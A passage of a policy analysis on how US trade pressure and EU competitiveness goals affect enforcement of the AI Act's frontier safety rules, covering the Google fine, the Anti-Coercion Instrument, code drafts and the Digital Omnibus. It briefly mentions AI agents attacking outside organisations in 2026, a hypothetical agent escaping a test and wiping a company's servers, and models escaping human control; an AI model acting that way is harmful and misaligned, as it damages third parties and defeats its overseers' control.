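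Trump replied the next day. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He promised an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 and wrote that the penalties "will be entirely reversed". Expansión's *La UE pagará un "precio muy alto" por multar a Google* (2026) explains that Section 301 lets Washington impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers discriminatory. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, was more restrained and said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

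Four months later, the investigation had still not formally begun. On 28 November, a Townhall opinion column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), urged Trump to open it. But according to SBS's Korean news report *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, Politico reported on 22 November that the USTR was preparing to investigate the DMA along with South Korean and Australian digital rules.

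Part of the delay is legal, because in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Tariffs under Section 301 require an investigation, findings, public comments and hearings, though the law firm Hunton thinks they will be harder to overturn (*USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, but that Trump could revive a dormant investigation from his first term into European digital taxes. Europe therefore gets more warning than it did in 2025, but has more reason to fear any tariffs that are imposed.

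On 25 November, the USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods under Section 301. USTR (2026) based them on excess manufacturing capacity and did not present them as retaliation over Google. The rate matches the ceiling in the trade deal. However, the proposal includes a threat to raise the EU rate to 20% if Washington finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The deal includes a European promise on digital policy, not to let telecoms companies charge American platforms for using their networks. Townhall complains that members of the European Parliament are considering changes that could allow such charges. *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman rejected the finding about excess capacity and said the EU expected the 15% ceiling to hold.

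Meanwhile, on 8 September, Google began putting one specialised search service, such as a hotel comparison site, at the top of its search results, with two more below it in less detail. Hotels, airlines and restaurants appear underneath without features such as live prices, according to The Indian Express' *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. Google called the change the biggest reduction in quality in its search engine's history, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning comes from Google.

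The fine itself probably mattered less to Google than the daily penalties that could have followed. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could charge it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each further day. For Alphabet that is about $55 million a day, which would add up to more than the original fine in under three weeks. Ziady (2026) reports in *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals* that Google had begun testing and introducing some changes before the decision, so the fine does not fully explain them. The new search page may not satisfy the Commission, but Google evidently did not expect Trump to spare it from having to comply.

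### How much a tariff threat deters

A tariff threat deters the EU only if backing down would lead to lower tariffs. Suppose that new American tariffs would cost Europe €20 billion a year, and that the chance of getting them is 60% if the Commission presses a case and 40% if it drops it. The expected cost of tariffs after pressing on is €12 billion, but €8 billion of that would have been there anyway. The threat really costs Europe

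(0.6 − 0.4) × €20 billion = €4 billion

If dropping the case reliably prevented the tariffs, the threat would be three times as strong.

These numbers are invented, but Trump's record suggests the first situation is closer to the truth. Less than 24 hours before he threatened the EU over Google, his administration had announced tariffs of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, over goods made with forced labour. Earlier in the year, he had nearly wrecked the trade deal by threatening to take over Greenland. The Commission could not have expected dropping the Google case to end American pressure.

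The proposed 20% rate could be a better deterrent because it depends on what the EU does. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so five more percentage points would mean up to €27 billion a year in duties, about thirty times the Google fine. The real figure would be lower, since some goods are exempt and higher prices reduce sales. American importers would initially pay the duties, and European exporters would bear only part of the cost. But if Washington publicly tied the higher rate to an AI case, European carmakers would immediately lobby Brussels about the case.

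### From search results to a frontier model

The Google case shows that the Commission will fine a large American company and order it to change a major product while Trump is threatening tariffs. An order against a frontier developer would be similar in some ways. The Commission would again make the decision, Virkkunen is responsible for both laws, and the company would have a lot of European revenue to lose.

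But Google's changes apply only in the EU. "Users outside the EU will not be impacted", its senior vice-president Nick Fox said. Americans lost nothing, so Trump could complain only about the money and the principle. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to retrain a model, the change would probably reach American users, and Trump could tell them that Brussels had made their chatbot worse. Frontier AI companies use a single model for every market, which helps EU rules spread but also makes an order to change the model more provocative than anything the Commission has done under the DMA.

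Washington can also put pressure on the companies. The opinion column *EU's multibillion-dollar Google fine raises questions about tech regulation* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has written to leading social media companies to say that censoring Americans to comply with foreign law might violate American consumer protection law. This argument would be hard to extend to better security for a model's parameters, but easier to use against a filter that makes a model refuse more questions. A developer that received such a letter might apply the filter only in Europe.

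Other differences make AI safety easier to defend than the DMA. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, called €4.6 billion from Google fines a "windfall" that would reduce what member states pay into the EU budget, which helped those who argue that the fines are a disguised tax. An order to test a model brings in no money. The White House would also find it awkward to defend a model that had just attacked American companies. Washington doesn't always side with the developer, since it suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 over its own security worries. The United States is less likely to retaliate when it also considers a model dangerous than when only the Europeans do.

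On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord under which the companies will police themselves with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, AP reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. American officials could still cite it as a reason for Brussels to stay out, but it also makes outside checks harder to dismiss as a purely European concern, particularly for Meta, which signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's code.

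### What the midterms change

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 does not give them control of trade policy. Townhall argues that Trump should now concentrate on actions that don't need Congress's approval, including the investigation of European digital rules. SBS reports worry in South Korea that he will put more pressure on allies, because Congress restrains him less in trade and foreign policy. Congress could pass a law taking back some of his tariff powers, but he could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The pressure may well increase over the next two years.

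Leicht suspects that neither American nor European voters will be happy to trust the EU with AI, and he expects Washington's resistance to outlast Trump. The Biden administration's record partly supports him. In 2021 the administration announced tariffs on Austria, Italy and Spain over their digital taxes, though it immediately suspended them to allow time for talks on a global tax agreement. Its January 2025 limits on chip exports covered 18 EU member states.

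Democrats in California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. A Democratic president from that part of the party would find an EU demand for test results familiar, though probably not an EU order to change a model. Leicht is likely right that Democrats would resist European control, but that isn't enough to support his argument, because diplomatic complaints deter the Commission much less than a 100% tariff does.

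### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a decision. Trump's demand that the EU reverse the Google fines or face a tariff closely fits that description.

The Commission examines the case, normally for up to four months. It then asks the Council to determine that coercion exists. The Council has eight to ten weeks and decides by qualified majority, the same voting rule as for most EU laws. The Commission next tries to settle the dispute through talks. If the talks fail, it can propose countermeasures, which a qualified majority of member states can block.

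Besides tariffs, the EU's possible countermeasures include restricting exports, shutting American companies out of public contracts, limiting investment, suspending some protection of intellectual property, and restricting services. Services matter most because American technology companies earn a lot in Europe, and tariffs on goods do not affect those earnings.

The EU appears never to have used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on several European countries over Greenland and Macron called for its use. Trump dropped the threat within days, and it is hard to know whether the instrument influenced his decision.

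The Council's voting rule is a serious weakness for the EU. Four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a decision. Germany has about 19%, Italy 13%, the Netherlands 4% and Ireland 1%, or 37% in total, and all four export heavily to the United States or host American companies. The Commission can fine a developer without such a vote, so it could start a dispute with Washington that member states would then refuse to back. Trump would therefore have good reason to test whether the EU would follow through.

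The instrument is also slow. Its first two stages can take more than six months, and a developer may replace a model in less time than that. It is therefore more useful as a standing threat than for protecting a particular AI case from American pressure.

### American chips and cloud services

American retaliation could go beyond tariffs because Europe relies on American computing. ECFR notes that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and that Mistral depends on American chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market, so many European companies and public bodies keep their data and software on American-owned systems.

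A chip embargo over an AI safety order would be an extreme step. It would hurt Nvidia and American cloud companies that need chips for their European data centres. Washington could more easily slow export licences or give Europe a lower place in the queue, and Europe would find either harder to prove. This dependence has not stopped the Commission from acting against the cloud companies. In June 2026 it proposed bringing Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA's strictest rules, according to the column that reported Haddad's remark.

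Defence is probably a bigger worry than either. Mint reports that the EU accepted the 2025 trade deal partly because Trump had threatened to reduce American security commitments. Such a threat needs no court approval, and European governments near Russia would take it very seriously.

### Which enforcement steps look usable

Europe can clearly still use requests for information. The AI Office sent its first a month after Trump's threat over Google and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in November. Washington does not appear to have retaliated against either round.

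The EU should also be able to test a model that is already on sale. Testing raises no revenue and changes nothing for American users, and American officials would struggle to present it as theft. They might object to Europeans handling a valuable model's parameters, but the AI Office could start with tests that do not need them. The Commission has not tried this yet, and its small staff is a more obvious obstacle than pressure from Trump.

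Moderate fines look usable too. Even the maximum AI Act fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be smaller than the one Google received in July, which had not led to any specific retaliation by early December. The Commission would find it easier to defend a fine for misleading answers than one for a safety decision on which experts disagree.

Orders that restrict a model only in the EU are harder to judge. The DMA shows that the Commission will force an American company to offer Europeans a different product, but making hotel listings less convenient is a much smaller step than withdrawing a model that European companies use every day. The Google case also took more than two years, whereas an order about a dangerous model might have to take effect within days, before officials in Brussels could clear it with the trade negotiators.

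An order forcing a developer to change a model worldwide would be the most valuable for global safety and the most likely to bring retaliation. The Commission has done nothing close to this since 2025. The best way to get such a change may be to test the model, show the developer a serious flaw and let it announce a fix as its own decision, rather than to order one.

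## Whether the turn to competitiveness weakened Europe's frontier safety rules

Besides American threats, EU leaders' own desire for faster growth and simpler rules might lead Brussels to go easy on frontier developers. They have wanted both since 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States, partly because of its technology rules. The Commission then promised to cut companies' reporting burden by at least a quarter. Costa (2026), in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*, called 2026 "the year of European competitiveness". Ireland put simpler regulation at the centre of its six months chairing the Council, according to Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*.

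Most of the EU's AI rules have little to do with frontier models, and the EU has loosened some of them much more than others.

### The AI Liability Directive

The clearest retreat came in February 2025, when the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive it had proposed in September 2022. Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. That is difficult when nobody can easily explain what the system did and the company holds most of the evidence.

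Under the directive, a court could have ordered a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, that was suspected of causing harm. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care. Once a victim had proved a fault, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. For systems not classed as high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court thought the causal link was excessively hard to prove.

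The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. It made the announcement on the last day of the Paris summit, which led some people to suspect a concession to Washington. But the Council had made little progress on the directive in more than two years, so the Commission's explanation is plausible too.

Victims still have the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim, and it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses.

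The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would probably have changed less for frontier developers. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and wipes the servers of a small software company in Tallinn. The company can't use the Product Liability Directive. It could have sued under the AI Liability Directive, but a general-purpose coding agent is usually not a high-risk system, so that directive would not have given it access to the developer's records. The company would also have had to prove that the developer was careless in containing the agent, which is likely to be harder than showing that the agent did the damage.

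The AI Liability Directive might have become more useful if the Parliament had amended it. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, recommended extending it to general-purpose AI in a 2024 study for the Parliament's research service. Courts might then have treated a breach of the AI Act's frontier duties as a fault, and victims could have enforced those duties without waiting for the AI Office. Some national laws may allow this anyway. Europe lost a possible backup for a small regulator when the Commission withdrew the directive, but the withdrawal did not remove any duty that frontier developers already had.

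### How the code's safety chapter changed between drafts

Drafts of the code of practice came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version in July 2025. The safety chapter got shorter, and a few of the changes weakened it.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six in November 2024, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research; four in March 2025, with others optional | The same four, plus a duty to look for others |
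| Outside scrutiny | March 2025: outside experts assess the risk, which includes testing the model | Outside experts test the model, with exceptions |
| Protection against theft | March 2025: at least level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation | Company sets its own goal, which must cover insiders and outsiders without state backing |
| Number of commitments | March 2025: 16 | 10 |

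The number of commitments fell from 16 to 10 mostly because the drafters merged some of them. Protection for staff who raise concerns, for example, became part of a broader commitment on responsibility for risk.

The list of risks caused the biggest political fight. In March 2025, several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to protest that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly met their objection. Signatories must look for such risks, but discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. Automated AI research is no longer listed separately either, though companies must still consider a model's ability to do it when they identify risks. This matters more for frontier safety, because a model that can improve its successors may create dangers that the 2025 list doesn't include.

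Dropping the RAND scale is a more definite loss. The minimum in the final code is close to the scale's Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. But without a named level, the AI Office has to argue with each company about whether its security is good enough.

The large American companies lobbied hard. In February 2025, Google's Kent Walker called the draft code a step in the wrong direction. Google objected to compulsory outside testing, among other things. Meta's Joel Kaplan called the requirements unworkable. In April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while campaigners had far less access.

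Still, the companies did not get all they wanted. The code kept outside testing and the rule that a company may not simply proceed when it finds a risk unacceptable, and Google signed it anyway. The lobbying probably explains some of the added flexibility, but the drafters also had good technical reasons to avoid fixed methods in a field that changes every few months. Their notes on why they dropped particular clauses would show whether the lobbying or the technical reasons mattered more.

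### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

Four months later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk rules and giving generative AI systems already on the market more time to mark their output as AI-generated. It did not propose delaying the rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk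 rules were due to apply.

The rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law, attributes the delays to late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up national authorities.

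The law also softened some duties. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Most AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machines, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

Lawmakers also tightened the Commission's proposal in places. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the Parliament added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The two institutions also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. Providers that consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules must still register them, but with less paperwork.

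People who wanted deregulation were disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gave itself more time. This judgment is somewhat harsh, since a delay of more than a year leaves job applicants and borrowers without protections they would otherwise have had. But she is right that most of the demanding high-risk rules remain.

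The Digital Omnibus did not change the testing, security and incident duties of frontier developers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, stayed on their original timetable.

The law did change how the Commission treats codes of practice. Under the original Act, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Now it can only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that codes have limited legal effect. Little changes for signatories, who can still rely on an adequate code. But the Commission has lost a power that might have given the code more authority over companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. The Commission had not used this power, and it is unclear whether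 general validity would have had that effect.

### New powers over chatbots

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more power, which makes it hard to describe the law as simple deregulation. The office is now the only authority that supervises most AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

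For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, interview people and make a company's promises binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

These powers cover AI systems, but the frontier safety duties apply to models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises when it investigates a chatbot, but relies on document requests and its own evaluations to check a model. An official who visits a laboratory to investigate whether a chatbot manipulates its users therefore can't use that visit to check how the company protects the model's parameters.

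The penalties differ too. A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion earns about €55 million a day, so the maximum daily penalty over a chatbot would be

0.05 × €55 million ≈ €2.7 million

After about seven months, the daily penalties for a chatbot would add up to more than the €600 million maximum fine for breaking the rules on models. A company that refused to fix its chatbot would lose more money every day, but one that refused to fix a model would face a single fine with a known maximum and could decide whether to accept it. Extending daily penalties to frontier models would be a simple way to strengthen the AI Act.

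The new powers could still help with frontier safety indirectly, because the AI Office will learn how to run investigations. But they could also distract the office, since complaints about chatbots and deepfakes are likely to be far more common than evidence of a dangerous model, and politicians will hear those complaints from voters. Under the law, the AI Office should get adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but its funding will be decided in the EU's budget negotiations.

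### Attention and deadlines

There is no public evidence that the Commission has moved frontier specialists into jobs promoting AI. There are clearer signs that attention has shifted. According to Uuk, the agenda for the AI Board's November 2026 meeting included industrial AI, products for small businesses and tests of self-driving vehicles. Members also discussed how to apply the Act and heard an update on technological developments, but frontier safety was only part of the meeting. The Board coordinates national governments, which have no direct role in supervising frontier models, so its agenda is weak evidence that the Commission is neglecting frontier safety.

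The Digital Omnibus saves companies time, but it also gave the Commission more work on ordinary AI. By September 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines for makers of regulated products and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. It must also arrange safety assessments for some systems that the AI Office supervises.

Late standards have not weakened the frontier rules as they did the rules for high-risk systems, because developers could use the code instead. The code also missed the Act's deadline of May 2025, but it arrived three weeks before the duties began. If the drafting had taken until 2026, the Commission could have argued for delaying the frontier rules on the same grounds it used for high-risk systems.

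The worst side effect of the delay may be that companies trust the deadlines less. A company that believed the Commission in July 2025 and spent money preparing for the high-risk rules saw its slower competitors get another 12 to 16 months. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that do not depend on when standards appear. That advice is sensible, although lawmakers also postponed the original dates, which were fixed too.

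Frontier developers have less reason than others to expect a delay, since their main duties already apply. One important deadline remains for providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, who must comply by 2 August 2027. If the EU moves that date, frontier developers will also learn that its deadlines can be postponed.

### The Dublin summit

The AI agents that attacked outside organisations in summer 2026 made safety harder for EU leaders to ignore. When enforcement began that August, Virkkunen said the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" and that Europe had anticipated this, Verdict reports. On 13 November, the 27 heads of state or government met in Dublin for their first summit discussion devoted to AI.

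They invited two speakers with different concerns. Arthur Mensch of Mistral spoke in the session on competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, spoke in the session on society and safety. Before the meeting, von der Leyen said the leaders would also discuss the risk of AI escaping human control, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*.

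Finland and Estonia made the most concrete request on safety. In a letter to other governments, they asked for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents and the ability to evaluate the most advanced models independently. They also wanted investment in European frontier models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The month before, Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points that would act if a developer lost control of a model. None of these governments presented safety as an alternative to growth.

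Afterwards, von der Leyen called for faster adoption of AI. She said that 37% of EU businesses had used it in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. She said technological sovereignty would require an investment of €500 billion or more and promised a financing proposal before the end of the month. Costa said that public trust requires clear oversight and that the EU's experience with the AI Act could help shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

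The Dublin summit therefore produced an investment commitment with an amount and a deadline. Neither InfoCom nor Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA, décisif pour les décennies* (2026) mentions a similar commitment to the incident plan or to testing models. This is only weak evidence of the leaders' priorities, because the summit was informal and nobody expected major decisions. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and whether the incident plan has staff and a budget by then would be better evidence of how seriously they take the danger.

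The reports from Dublin also contain no call to loosen the frontier rules. Mistral had signed the 2025 letter asking for a pause, and it rejects American executives' calls to slow AI development, according to 24hod.sk's *EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (2026). But Mensch asked the leaders for speed, money and closer coordination.

### Why the frontier rules survived

A cynical explanation is that the frontier rules survived because hardly any European companies have to follow them. These systemic-risk rules affect a handful of developers, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers in every member state. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiations on the Digital Omnibus missed their April 2026 target because of disagreements over the Act's list of regulated products. Governments were arguing about machines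 and medical devices, while the duties of OpenAI and Google stayed largely unchanged.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the final negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and preferred codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had a promising developer in Aleph Alpha. Governments were much less keen on frontier rules when they thought they had national champions at the frontier. If that is still true, a successful European laboratory could weaken support for the rules, even though Finland and Estonia hope that European models would give the EU more influence over AI.

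But the explanation doesn't account for every decision. The companies that signed the July 2025 letter, including Mistral, were European, yet the Commission still refused to pause the frontier rules. It left those rules unchanged again that November, months before Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, so the 2026 incidents can't explain its choice. Having a finished code probably mattered a lot, and a retreat would also have looked like giving in to Trump.

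Other critics worry more about how the Commission will enforce the text than about the text itself. Virkkunen is responsible for both technological sovereignty and the AI Act, and the AI Office both promotes and polices AI. Its superiors want adoption to rise from 37% to 60%, which gives it a reason to avoid an order that would disrupt a model European companies use every day. The Commission might therefore protect European customers of an American producer, with much the same result as the protection of domestic producers that people usually fear from regulators.

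The Commission's fines on Google show that a focus on growth does not stop it from acting against big American companies. They only partly show whether it would enforce safety rules, because the Digital Markets Act can help European businesses that compete with Google or depend on it, while a safety order against OpenAI might leave them with a worse chatbot for a few months and no benefit. The AI Office sent its first questions within a month of getting its powers, which is evidence that it would not simply do nothing, but questions don't disrupt anybody's work.

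Both explanations could be right, since rules are easier to keep when nobody enforces them strictly, but they imply different patterns of enforcement. If the rules survived because they burden few Europeans, the Commission should be willing to press American developers, and governments should object when it presses Mistral or a publicly funded European laboratory. If the push for adoption weakens enforcement, the Commission should be most lenient wherever European companies depend heavily on a model, whoever built it. The clearest evidence would be how the AI Office treats two developers with similar gaps in their safety reports, one with many European business customers and one with few.

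A staff shortage could cause the same weak enforcement without any political motive. If the staff due to join in 2027 arrive and the AI Office still only asks questions, a shortage will be a much less convincing explanation. EU law also lets citizens request internal documents, though the Commission can withhold papers about open investigations. A note from an industrial policy official asking the AI Office to drop or delay a case would be strong evidence that the push for adoption had weakened enforcement.
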